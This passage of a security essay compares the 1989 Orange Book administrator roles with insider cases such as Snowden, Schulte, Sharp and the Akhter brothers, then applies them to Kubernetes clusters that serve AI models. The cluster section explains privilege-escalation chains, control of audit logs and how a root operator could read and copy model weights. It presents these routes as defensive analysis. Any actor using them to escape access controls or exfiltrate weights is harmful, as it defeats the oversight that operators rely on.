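| Deliberate misuse | An operator can't change clearances; an administrator can | No technical limit | No technical limit |

The protection against hostile code hardly depends on the number of people. If Hale reads his mail at an ordinary user's level, a hostile attachment runs at that level too. It can't write to the user records or press the secure attention key for him. The 1989 guide mainly addresses hostile code, so a one-person site still gets most of the intended benefit.

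The benefit disappears if an administrator stays at the administrator's level all day to avoid switching, at least on a system that allows ordinary programs to run there. On the XTS-400, his mail program wouldn't start at that level, so he had to return to the lower one to use it. With SELinux and Linux capabilities, the benefit depends more on his habits and the site's settings.

Roles protect against error less than the table suggests, because the most damaging mistakes often happen while an administrator is doing administrative work. The role stops Hale from changing a clearance when he meant to mount a tape, but not from typing the wrong name in the user editor. A second person reading the audit record might catch that mistake, but a site with one administrator has nobody else to read it.

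A small site with only one administrator can get some of the protection of separate roles without hiring two more. A manager who can't run the machine can still keep the security office's list of approved clearances, ask for a printed list of users every month, and compare the two. The administrator could alter the printout, so it is safer for the manager to watch him produce it.

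## 2005 to 2026: insider cases as a test of divided administration

The evaluators of Multics and the XTS-400 checked how each product separated administrator roles. They did not count how many administrators at customer sites later abused their positions. A fair test would compare sites that divided the roles with sites that used a shared root account over the same years, counting the administrators and the cases of abuse in each group.

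None of the studies and court cases discussed below makes that comparison, and none identifies the system involved as a B2 or B3 product. They are indirect evidence, showing what insiders did on other systems, from which one can infer which divisions of power would have hindered them.

### Why silence would prove little

The lack of known betrayals on B2 and B3 systems is weak evidence that divided roles worked. Relatively few sites installed these systems, so few betrayals would be expected even if the roles did nothing. Many of those sites handled classified information and employed administrators who had passed background investigations. If these administrators were unusually honest, the screening may be the reason. An agency that caught an administrator stealing secrets might also keep the case quiet, because a trial could reveal more secrets.

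A lack of recorded successes isn't evidence that divided administration failed, because prevention leaves few traces. If an operator wanted to raise a friend's clearance and found that he had no command for it, no crime took place and nobody wrote a report. Failures are easier to find because they may end up in court.

An absence of public cases would be weak evidence that dividing administrator roles prevents betrayals. Suppose 100 sites each employed five administrators for ten years, a total of 5,000 administrator-years. At the rate assumed earlier, one betrayal per 1,000 administrators a year, there would be about five betrayals. If one in ten became public, the expected number of public cases would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 61%. If divided roles had prevented half of the betrayals, that chance would be about 78%.

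If the two possibilities start out equally likely, learning that there were no public cases raises the probability that the roles had helped only from 50% to about 56%.

### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

The best figures come from ordinary workplaces. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage between 1996 and 2002 in American banks, government offices, telecommunications firms and other critical organizations. The researchers worked for the US Secret Service and for CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. They found the cases in news and court databases and Secret Service files, then read the investigators' records and interviewed people who had worked on the cases. The study excluded insiders whose main aim was theft or financial gain.

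The typical offender was a technical employee with a grudge. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases, and 59% of the insiders had left the organization before they attacked it.

Employers gave 57% of the insiders system administrator access when they hired them, and another 33% had some other form of privileged access. Many had lost that access by the time of the attack.

| Access when hired | Share of insiders | Of these, share who still legitimately had the same access at the time of the attack |
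|---|---|---|
| System administrator | 57% | 15% |
| Other privileged access | 33% | 40% |

Based on the percentages, about four of 26 administrators and six of 15 other privileged users still had their original access. One more insider had become an administrator. So only about a quarter of the insiders had powerful access that their employer still meant them to have. Dividing the powers of current administrators would have restrained this group directly.

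For the rest, the obvious remedy was to remove all their access when they left. In 26% of the cases, the employer had not disabled the insider's access. In one of the other cases, a company closed a dismissed administrator's own account but forgot to disable his remote access and did not change the root password. He got back in after business hours and took the system down for three days.

Divided administration is still relevant to these cases, because former administrators often relied on something they had known or done while employed. A fifth of the insiders attacked through an unauthorized account they had created. An operator who has no command for creating users would find it much harder to create one. Another 15% used shared administrator accounts. Among the organizations for which the researchers had the information, 65% had not changed their shared passwords when an employee left.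 The Orange Book's requirement for individual logins addresses the problem of shared accounts without requiring separate roles.

Insiders tried to hide their identity or actions in 76% of the cases, but logs still helped to identify the culprit in 70%. Many logs therefore survived even without the separate Auditor that the 1989 guide recommended. These cases probably overstate how well logs survive in general, because insiders who erased every trace were less likely to be caught and included in the study.

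Hardly anyone seems to have been reading the logs before the attacks. Victims usually discovered an attack because data looked wrong or a system stopped working, and in 71% of the cases those who noticed included people outside the security staff, such as customers. A separate Auditor who reads the log only after a database has been deleted can help convict the attacker but can't prevent the loss.

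Keeney and colleagues recommended technical controls that enforce separation of duties and a two-person rule for system administration, so that one insider could not release malicious code without help. Their reasoning follows from how the attacks worked, but they did not compare organizations with and without such controls, so they could not measure the benefit.

One of their cases also shows how a second person can fail. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer moved the company's production software onto a single server, while a coworker held the only backup tapes. Custody of the tapes was therefore separate from control of the server, perhaps by accident, until the administrator intimidated the coworker into handing over the tapes. After the company dismissed him, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off some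 80 employees.

The 57% figure alone does not show whether administrators are more likely than others to sabotage their employers, because that depends on how many administrators there were. Administrators committing over half the sabotage would be alarming in a company with 50 administrators among 10,000 employees, but it is what chance would predict in a ten-person internet company where six people know the root password. About 40% of the organizations whose size was known had 100 employees or fewer, and 63% of all the organizations were in information and telecommunications. Only one of the 49 was in the defense industry, so the study provides little evidence about screened staff on classified systems.

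A later study, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), analyzed more cases. It used 54 acts of insider sabotage from a collection of 150 insider crimes to build a simulation model of how such sabotage develops. It had the same limitation as the earlier work, because all 54 cases were sabotage and so could not be used to measure how often sabotage happens where administrators have divided powers.

The court cases that follow have the opposite weakness. They are few, and they are famous because the damage was large. But the records are detailed enough to ask what effect a particular division of power would have had.

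### Snowden and the guarded machine room

Edward Snowden worked for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, for much of the time as a system administrator. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) estimates that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The Justice Department charged him in June 2013 with theft of government property and offenses under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since, so no court has tried the case.

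Snowden's position let him administer systems, reach large numbers of documents, and get copies out of the building. B3 roles would have done little to limit his access to documents. The 1989 guide left that risk to background checks, and Snowden had passed his. If he had been only an operator, a B3 system might have prevented him from changing other people's access.

A rule that someone else must approve every transfer to removable media would have been more relevant. It might have stopped him, or at least forced him to deceive a colleague repeatedly over nine months. An independent reviewer of the logs would also have had those nine months to notice something. But the logs alone may not have deterred him, since he identified himself publicly within days of the first news reports.

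The NSA responded with 40 measures, which it called Secure-the-Net. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators in June 2013, and in August he spoke of cutting the number of administrators by about 90%. Congress later asked for an audit, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the measures at four sites between January and July 2016.

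| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new system administration model | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users' activities with technology | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
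| Reduce the number of people authorized to transfer data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The new model, finished in December 2014, applied least privilege by dividing administrators into three tiers and giving each tier only the access its tasks required. The tiers served much the same purpose as the roles listed in the 1989 guide. The NSA also removed privileged access from users who didn't need it.

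The two-person measure controlled only entry to computer rooms, and an administrator can often copy files over a network from an ordinary office. The rule does help prevent someone from walking up to a server and removing a disk. But at three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the rooms, so either person could reach the machines once both had entered.

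The attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them justify getting it back. It then reported a reduction, but the auditors thought the new count should have been the baseline for measuring any reduction, and the number rose steadily afterwards.

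The same thing happened with the people allowed to move data on removable media, whom the NSA calls data transfer agents. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 it asked everyone to reapply, compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and declared the measure complete. It kept approving more agents over the next 12 months. This was arguably the most important of the seven measures against Snowden's kind of theft, because these agents are authorized to carry data out of a system.

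FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press account of the declassified version of the audit, is too generous in crediting the NSA with having culled its system administrators. The auditors accepted that the NSA had removed some people's access, but they rejected the claim that the total number of privileged users had fallen.

The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and that no plan could remove all insider risk. The auditors agreed with both points but still faulted the agency for acting without a strategy. They said it did not assess the risks to its operating environment until April 2016, when many of the measures were already in place.

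The audit can't show whether the measures worked against insiders, because the auditors tested only whether controls existed and whether people followed them. They also did not choose their sites by statistical sampling. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who expects divided administration to work without sustained effort. The NSA had money, expertise, orders from its director and oversight from Congress, but three years later it had not fully carried out five of the seven measures.

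### Schulte and the shared passwords

Joshua Schulte was a software developer at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that wrote its hacking tools. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about those tools under the name Vault 7. A first jury failed to agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted Schulte in July 2022 of stealing and passing on the material. In February 2024, a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for offenses involving child sexual abuse images.

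The most useful account of conditions at the center is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). Prosecutors put it in evidence, and an excerpt became public when Senator Ron Wyden obtained it, as *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity* describes. The task force found that users of the development network shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable media, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Nobody had set up user activity monitoring or robust server auditing.

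Developers at the center could therefore write the software, administer the network that held it, and access the backups. In the 1989 guide's terms, they combined the powers of an ordinary user, an Operator and a System Programmer. *The Other Things the Press Missed by Ignoring the Schulte Prosecution* (2020), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, describes trial evidence that Schulte copied a backup several months old and had set an administrator password for the files.

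Managers had tried to take away some of his power. Prosecutors told the jury that he had lost administrator rights over parts of the network shortly before the theft, but that he still controlled an underlying server and used it to restore them. This is an example of role dominance, in which anyone who controls the layer that the access rules run on can undo decisions made in those rules. The managers needed to remove his control of the server first.

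Denying developers access to backups would probably have been the most effective separation. Developers need the current version of their own project, but they seldom need old copies of every project. Giving each administrator a personal password would have been the next most effective measure. A two-person rule would have achieved little while people shared passwords, because one person could have entered both passwords.

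Better records would have greatly helped the CIA detect and measure the theft. The agency did not know about it until WikiLeaks announced it a year later, and the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Prosecutors also said that Schulte had deleted logs, so an audit trail would have needed to be on a machine that he and his fellow developers didn't administer.

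The task force added that, if the thief had given the data to a foreign state and no one had published it, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Similarly, a lack of reported thefts from B2 and B3 systems would not show that none had occurred, because sites can report only the thefts they notice.

Clearances and official approval would not have helped. Schulte was cleared to work at the center, which had not divided most of its tools into compartments with separate permissions. The network had passed its security certification and met every CIA requirement then in force. The agency's reviews of privileged users concentrated on its main office network and overlooked developers on systems like this one, even though those developers had more dangerous access.

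The case includes a rare comparison between two stores of data exposed to the same insider. The finished versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder, and the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have them. This may support narrower access, but the folder also held several terabytes, which made it harder to copy. As emptywheel pointed out, the task force's account of what WikiLeaks had released went out of date within weeks, when WikiLeaks published the source code of another tool. The task force's judgement may still be right, but it rests partly on what WikiLeaks had chosen not to publish by October 2017.

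### Sharp and the one-day logs

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment, and had administrator access to the company's rented cloud servers and source code repository. In December 2020 he used that access to copy gigabytes of confidential data. He also cut the retention period for some logs to one day. In January 2021 he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, for the return of the data.

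By then the company had put him on the team investigating the theft. When the FBI searched his home, he denied everything. He then approached reporters as a whistleblower and accused the company of covering up a break-in by an outsider. The company's shares fell by about a fifth. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 to wire fraud, lying to the FBI and damaging a protected computer. That May, a New York judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

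Sharp is the closest modern counterpart to Hale, the invented administrator who also controls the audit trail. Sharp could read the data and set how long the logs of his access were kept. Administrators routinely shorten log retention to save money on storage, so he didn't need to break into the logging system or delete records by hand.

A separate Auditor would have helped here more than in any of the other cases. If someone else had controlled the retention settings, or if the cloud service had copied each record to an account that Sharp could not administer, the company would have known more about what he took. It might also have suspected him sooner, because someone who did not run the servers would have been well placed to question a request to cut retention to one day.

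Putting him on the investigating team violated separation of duty in the bookkeeper's sense. Managers chose the team, so no software could have prevented this. A rule that nobody with administrator access to the stolen data may investigate the theft would have excluded him, though at a small company it might also exclude everyone who understood the servers.

Separating the roles would have done less to prevent the copying. If Sharp's job really required access to the data, he could have taken it with or without control of the logs. A tighter limit on which data a developer could reach might have reduced the amount he took. The logs still contained a clue to his identity, but only because the service he used to conceal his internet connection happened to drop out briefly and a record of his home IP address survived.

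### The Akhter brothers and 96 databases

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington contractor that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. A grand jury indicted the brothers on 13 November 2025 for conspiring to delete government databases, and the Justice Department made the charges public in December in *Two Virginia Men Arrested*.

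According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company dismissed both men on the afternoon of 18 February 2025 and disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. He tried to get in five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb's account still worked. At 4:56 Muneeb allegedly blocked other users from changing one agency's database and then deleted it. By 5:52 he had allegedly deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds. The databases included investigation files and requests for government records.

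The obvious mistake was closing one brother's account but leaving the other's open. Former employees in the 2005 study exploited the same kind of oversight. Closing both accounts promptly would have stopped this attack, even without dividing administrator roles.

But the oversight did so much damage because one account could delete so many databases. If Muneeb had needed a colleague's approval to delete each live database, he would probably have been stopped at the first. Even a compulsory one-hour delay would have given the company time to notice that he was still connected. Assigning different administrators to different agencies' data would have limited him to deleting only some of the databases. The older division between operators and security administrators might not have helped, because managing databases can look like routine operating work.

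A protected log would have recorded the deletions but is unlikely to have deterred Muneeb, because an audit trail works best against someone who wants to keep his job. According to the indictment, he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs three minutes after the first deletion, so he did care about evidence. But about a quarter of an hour later Sohaib predicted that the authorities would probably raid the house, and the deletions continued for another 38 minutes. Keeney and colleagues found a similar attitude in their cases: 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be.

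The AI tool also weakens a lesser argument for separate roles. The 1989 guide noted that each role needs different skills, so a site might hope that an operator who went beyond his role wouldn't know what to type. The Justice Department alleges that the brothers asked the tool whenever they didn't know a database command. Sites therefore have to separate roles by limiting what each account can do, because its holder can look up unfamiliar commands in seconds.

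A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The court set his sentencing for 9 September. Muneeb had signed a plea agreement, but he was writing to the court from prison to withdraw it, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. This account of his role therefore relies mainly on the prosecution's allegations.

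Opexus also failed to screen them out at hiring, before the question of how to divide administrator roles arose. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, and Sims reported that the company dismissed them when it found out.

### What each separation might have done

The cases don't point to one missing role. The judgements in this table are estimates of what would have happened under divided administration, and they can't be verified.

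| Separation | Snowden | Schulte | Sharp | Muneeb Akhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator kept apart from security administrator (B2) | Little effect on copying | Might have stopped him restoring his rights, if it covered the server underneath | Little effect on copying | Probably none |
| Separate Auditor with protected logs | Might have exposed him during the nine months | Would probably have shortened the year before discovery | Would have preserved the deleted evidence | Better evidence, but probably no prevention |
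| Second person approves exports or deletions | Might have prevented or slowed it | Might have prevented it, but not with shared passwords | Might have prevented or slowed it | Would probably have prevented most of it |
| Two people at the machine room door | Probably none | Probably none | None, since the servers were rented | None, since he worked remotely |

Of the first three rows, the B2 requirement is the weakest. Three of the four men mainly wanted to copy data, which the Orange Book's roles did little to prevent. Requiring a second person's approval looks strongest, but it goes beyond what the Orange Book required. It is also the most expensive, because somebody has to be available at all hours to approve legitimate work.

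Hindsight makes the controls in every row look more effective. It is easy to devise a rule that would have blocked a known theft, but an insider who faced that rule might have found another way. Schulte, for example, did not give up when his managers removed his administrator rights.

### Ding and the limits of administrator roles

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software for the machines in its data centers that train AI models. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the networks and the software that coordinates thousands of processors, and he did not misuse an administrator's account. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of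 economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Dividing Google's administrators into all six of the 1989 guide's roles would not have hindered him, because he did not need to raise his clearance, mount a backup tape or alter a log. In the guide's terms, he was an ordinary user reading files he was authorized to read.

Mandatory labels might have restrained him a little more, because the Orange Book's rule on writing could have blocked the transfer to his personal account. But such a rule would be hard to follow at a company whose engineers constantly exchange documents with suppliers, and it would not stop anyone from photographing a screen. Narrower access to documents or a check on bulk copying to outside accounts would have been easier to adopt, and neither depends on how Google divides administrator roles.

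Requiring a second person's approval would have worked only if that colleague was alert. Prosecutors said that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

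## The same roles in an AI cluster

Ding copied documents about Google's training machines but did not administer the machines. Administrators of such machines can get more direct access to the models, because a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, have to be in a computer's memory whenever the model trains or answers a question.

AI developers join hundreds or thousands of machines into a cluster and use scheduling software to assign programs to machines. Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014, is a common choice, though some developers use other schedulers, especially for large training runs. This section uses Kubernetes as its example because its documentation is public and describes the system's most dangerous permissions in unusual detail.

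### How a cluster runs a model

According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a cluster has a control plane that manages it and worker machines, called nodes, that run programs. In production, the control plane usually runs on several computers so that one failure doesn't stop the cluster.

Suppose Ortiz, now a researcher at an AI developer, wants to start a model that answers users' questions:

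1. She sends a request to the *API server*, the main entrance to the cluster. It checks who she is and whether she may make this request, and then applies any further rules the site has set, a step called admission control.
2. The API server records the request in *etcd*, the database that stores the state of the cluster, including everyone's permissions.
3. The scheduler chooses a node for her *pod*, a small group of packaged programs that run together.
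4. On that node, a program called the *kubelet* starts the pod, which loads the weights into the memory of the node and its graphics processors (GPUs).

A training job follows the same path, except that it may need hundreds of pods running at once.

Many requests come from programs instead of people. For example, one program restarts failed pods, and another installs new versions of software. Each uses a *service account*, a login for a program.

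Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains the usual way to grant permissions, role-based access control (RBAC). A *role* lists permitted actions, such as reading pod logs. A *binding* gives that role to particular people, groups or service accounts, either across the whole cluster or within one *namespace*, a named division of the cluster that might be reserved for one team.

RBAC has no deny rules, so permissions only accumulate. If one binding makes Hale an auditor and another makes him an administrator, he has both sets of powers, and no third role can take any away. RBAC also cannot forbid anyone from holding both roles, a restriction the Common Criteria offered as an option.

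The API server stops users from creating a role with permissions they lack, or binding anyone to such a role, unless they hold a special right to do so. To grant any access a colleague might need, Hale, as identity administrator, must therefore either have all that access himself or hold a right that exempts him from this rule. Either way, he can give himself any access he can give to others.

### The six roles and their present equivalents

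Job titles vary from company to company, so the matches in this table are approximate.

| 1989 role | Nearest present job | What the job controls | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Administrator | Identity and key administrator | Logins, groups, roles, bindings and encryption keys | Logins often come from a company-wide system whose own administrators decide who is in which group |
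| Secure Operator | On-call operator | Restarting jobs; emptying and repairing nodes | The 1989 operator had a short list of commands, but a repair may need root on the node |
| Auditor | Security monitoring team | Collecting and reading logs | Whoever configures the API server decides what goes into its log |
| Account Administrator | Quota and billing administrator | Limits on processors, memory and storage; payment | Quotas help to decide which team can train a model, so they matter more than bills did |
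| Operator | On-call operator or storage team | Backups of saved models and of the cluster's database | Direct access to that database amounts to control of the cluster |
| System Programmer | Platform engineers | Node images, deployment pipelines and the cloud account | They work on the live system all day, and the cloud provider has powers beneath theirs |

The Account Administrator is the closest match. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* describes quotas that limit how much processor time, memory and disk space a namespace can use. Someone with the built-in "admin" role for a namespace can create roles there but can't change the namespace's quota, so whoever runs a project doesn't decide how much of the cluster it may use.

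The Operator is much more powerful in an AI cluster than in 1989, when the role dominated no other. Backup software in a cluster may need direct access to etcd. According to the Kubernetes project, etcd has no widely accepted system of separate permissions, so any client certificate that grants access typically allows the client to read and write everything. A storage engineer who holds that certificate for backups could use it to rewrite the cluster's permissions.

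The Orange Book assumes a single system with one TCB. In a cluster, each node has its own operating system and root account, and Kubernetes roles restrict only requests to the API server. A site that rents its machines has to divide permissions in at least three places: the nodes, the cluster and the cloud account. An on-call operator with a modest role in the cluster might still have root on every node.

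The cloud account lies underneath the other two, as Schulte's server lay underneath the permissions his managers had removed. An engineer who controls it can typically copy a node's disk or replace its software without going through the API server. The provider's staff may be able to do the same, and the customer doesn't choose them or assign their roles. Gligor didn't distinguish a site's programmers from a manufacturer's, but the distinction matters more when the outside company runs the machines every day.

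The guide's main safeguard against the System Programmer was to confine his work to maintenance mode, but constant software change undermines this in a cluster. Platform engineers update a few nodes at a time while the rest keep working, often through a pipeline that installs new software automatically, so the most powerful role is always present during ordinary operation.

A partial substitute is a node operating system that nobody edits in place. Kubernetes' *Security* recommends specialized operating systems for nodes, typically read-only, with only the services that containers need. To make a lasting change, an engineer then has to build a new image, which a colleague can inspect before deployment.

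### Narrow rights that amount to full control

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists rights that let people exceed the limits of their roles. Several look harmless.

| Right | What it seems to allow | What it can amount to |
|---|---|---|
| List Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys | Seeing which ones exist | Reading them all, because the list includes their contents |
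| Create pods in a namespace | Starting programs | Acting as any service account in that namespace |
| "Get" on a node's proxy | Reading information about the node | Running commands in every pod on it |
| Create storage volumes | Adding disk space | Reaching the node's own files |
| Create and approve certificate requests | Routine paperwork for logins | Logging in under any name |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Tidying up | Relaxing the security rules for its pods |
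| Impersonate | Testing what a colleague can see | Having that colleague's rights |

Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* lists some of the same risks for the company's managed Kubernetes service, including rights over storage volumes and certificates.

A role that grants few rights can still be powerful if one of them is the right to create pods. When someone asks to create a pod, the API server checks whether that person may create pods in that namespace. The pod then runs under a service account, whose permissions may exceed that person's own.

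Suppose Petrov, an on-call operator, may create pods in one namespace but may not read or change any roles. A backup program in the same namespace has a service account that can list every Secret in the cluster. Petrov can start a pod under that account, and the pod can then list the Secrets. If one of them holds the login of a cluster administrator, Petrov can log in as that administrator, even though each step leading up to the login was permitted for either Petrov or the service account.

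In Gligor's terms, Petrov dominates the backup account and the backup account dominates the administrator, so Petrov dominates the administrator. A reviewer therefore needs to trace what a role can reach through any chain of other accounts, which the list of Petrov's rights doesn't show. He can also come to dominate more accounts without anyone editing his role, if a colleague installs a program with a powerful service account in Petrov's namespace.

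The Kubernetes developers designed the default roles with this in mind. Users with the "edit" role can't view or change roles, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that they can gain the access of any service account in the namespace. Users with the "view" role can't read Secrets, because Secrets may contain a service account's credentials. The documentation advises sites to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak, put work that needs different levels of trust in separate namespaces, and run powerful pods on as few nodes as possible.

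Members of *system:masters* need no chain of accounts because they bypass every RBAC check. Removing their bindings therefore has no effect. A site can connect an outside program to authorize requests, but the API server never sends it this group's requests. The permission rules can't limit the group's members for the same reason that file permissions can't limit root.

The group exists because somebody has to create the first roles before anyone has permission to create them. After that, a site doesn't need the group for daily work and can, for example, keep the credential locked away except in emergencies. A login certificate often records the membership, and anyone with a copy is then probably a superuser until the certificate expires or the site replaces the authority that issued it.

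The Kubernetes documentation suggests giving other administrators an ordinary account with the right to impersonate a more powerful one when necessary. The stated aim is to avoid accidental changes. The impersonation step resembles B3's "distinct auditable action", but it does little against a dishonest administrator, who can impersonate the more powerful account as easily as he could log in to it.

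### Who controls the audit log

The API server can record each request it receives. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that a policy file sets the level of detail for each kind of request, from nothing to the full text of the request and the reply. At the "metadata" level, the record would show that Hale had created a binding and when. One level up, it would also include the binding itself, with Ortiz's name and the role he gave her.

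The API server logs nothing without a policy file. The first rule in the file that matches a request determines how much the server records, and a rule can apply to a named user. A rule near the top that excluded Hale would override any later rules for Hale's requests.

No RBAC permission covers changes to this policy, because the file's location is one of the options that someone sets when starting the API server. The platform engineers can change those options and files, so they control the log. In a managed cluster, the cloud provider largely controls it. To make an auditor independent, a site has to keep other administrators from accessing the control plane machines, because writing a role for the auditor isn't enough.

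The same options set how many days the server keeps old log files, a setting like the one Sharp cut to one day. It is safer to have the server also send each logged event to a separate system. By default, it sends events in batches from a buffer that holds 10,000 and discards events if the buffer overflows. In the documentation's example, a server handles 100 requests a second and logs two events for each, so the buffer holds about 50 seconds of events.

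A stricter setting makes a request fail if the server can't log it. A logging failure would then stop people from managing the cluster, perhaps while they were trying to fix an emergency. The 1989 guide allowed for the same choice. Gligor wrote that a system whose audit log had filled up might halt further activity until the Auditor intervened.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, direct requests to a node's kubelet or to etcd bypass the API server, so they escape both the audit log and admission control. Even a complete log can mislead about who was responsible for an action. When Petrov's pod lists the Secrets, the record presumably shows the backup program's service account rather than Petrov, and an investigator has to find the earlier record of who started the pod.

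### Repairing a node with a model in its memory

Petrov is on call when a node serving a model starts returning errors. The model's weights are in the node's GPU memory, and perhaps also in its main memory and on its disk.

If he can, he should empty the node before he starts work, which in effect puts that one machine in maintenance mode. He marks the node as closed to new pods, waits for the existing ones to finish or move, and then clears it. Gligor mentioned a similar precaution for the Secure Operator, who might have to remove the data and clear the system before shutting it down for maintenance. This is easier in a cluster than it was on a single computer, because other nodes can take over the work.

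But some faults appear only while the model is running. A GPU may slow down when it gets hot, or one node in a training job may hang waiting for data from another. To find the cause, Petrov logs in to the live node as root.

Suppose the site has separated his role well. He has root on this node for the repair, but only a minor role in the cluster. He can't create users, change anyone's permissions, raise a team's quota or install new software on the other nodes. He also can't delete the cluster's audit log, which is on machines he doesn't administer. Hostile code that takes over his session has the same limits. These limits correspond to the B2 division between operators and administrators.

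None of them prevents him from reading the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that, without special protection, weights and users' prompts are unencrypted in host memory during inference, and a sufficiently privileged person can read them. Petrov has that privilege because he has root on the host. He doesn't have to go through the API server, so no role applies and no entry appears in the cluster's audit log. The node may keep its own log, but he could use his root access to alter it.

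The 1989 guide relied on screening operators. Screening matters even more in a cluster, because the on-call rota may give many people root access to machines that hold the same valuable file.

Splitting a model across machines helps only a little. If each of four nodes holds a quarter of the weights, repairing one node exposes only that quarter, but an operator with access to all four can collect the full set. Many models don't need to be split. Asad and Grunseid tested one with 229 billion parameters, most of them presumably stored in about four bits each. Its weights would take up roughly 114 gigabytes, which fits in the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a single GPU of the type they used.

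Petrov would still have to get the weights out. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 114 gigabytes takes about a minute and a half. If the site limited the connection to 100 megabits, the transfer would take about two and a half hours, which would give a monitoring team some chance to notice. This limit works only if somebody other than the node's operator controls the network.

The repair can also weaken the protections the roles were meant to provide. Any pod on the node may have a service account's credentials in its memory or files, and Petrov can read those as well. If a monitoring program with the right to read every Secret runs there, a temporary root login on one machine could lead to control of the cluster. Where powerful pods run therefore matters as much to his role as its written permissions.

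### Logs, second approvals and time limits

Logs under separate control are the modern form of the independent Auditor. Each node sends its records to a system that only the monitoring team can administer, so Petrov can't erase records already sent. For high-assurance sites, Kubernetes recommends cryptographic protection to make logs tamper-proof and confidential, and suggests an authenticated time source. A log can show that Petrov logged in and which commands he ran. As root he could stop the program that sends the records, but the gap would be visible. Recording that one program on the node has read another's memory is much harder, so the log might show his login and nothing suspicious after it.

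A site could require a **second person's approval** either at login or for each sensitive command. RBAC doesn't offer this because it checks each request against one user's permissions. The site could add a check in admission control, for example by rejecting a change to a role binding unless the approval system has recorded a colleague's consent. Direct requests to the kubelet and etcd would bypass this check, so the site would have to close those routes first.

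For the repair, a colleague would more likely approve Petrov's login to the node, as in Gligor's two-person login for System Programmers. The ticket describes a real fault, so the approver can judge whether the node needs repair, but he cannot tell what Petrov will do after logging in. To prevent the theft of the weights, he would have to watch the session and understand it. Approval works better for platform engineers, because a second engineer can read a proposed node image before anyone installs it, with no emergency under way.

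**Temporary access** removes the standing privilege. Suppose a site has 20 operators who all have root on its nodes all year, a total of about 175,000 person-hours of access. If they get root only for repairs, and there are 300 two-hour repairs a year, the total falls to 600 hours. A thief who steals an operator's password at a random moment is then almost 300 times less likely to get root with it, as long as he can't request access himself.

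A time limit helps much less against Petrov. He gets access whenever a node in his care breaks down, and nodes in a busy cluster break down often. A genuine two-hour repair gives him more than enough time to make a copy that takes minutes. The limit does prevent him from returning whenever he likes, and it ties each period of access to a fault that somebody can check.

Both remedies also require a powerful new program, because Kubernetes bindings don't expire by themselves. The program adds a binding when a colleague approves the request and removes it later. To do this, it must either hold every permission it grants or be exempt from the rule against granting permissions it lacks. Whoever administers the program can grant access without approval and so dominates everyone who depends on it.

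### Keys outside the cluster

A site can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key elsewhere. According to Kubernetes, a *hardware security module*, a device built to hold keys, can use a key without letting anyone copy it. Separate administrators manage the key, which the cluster's operators can't export.

This closes the gap that backups left in Gligor's scheme. A storage engineer who copies the encrypted weights, or a technician who takes a disk, gets nothing useful. The key service can also record every request somewhere the platform engineers don't control. If it released the key twelve times on a day when the site started ten copies of the model, somebody should investigate the two extra releases.

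The node still has to decrypt the weights before the model can run, and Petrov doesn't need the key if he can read the decrypted weights. He might also use the node to request the key from the key service, with the credentials of the program that normally requests it. The service would need a way to distinguish an untouched program from one under an operator's control.

### Confidential computing

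*Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep a machine's administrator from reading the programs that run on it. It is the only one of these remedies that tries to stop the reading itself. On current AI servers it works roughly as follows:

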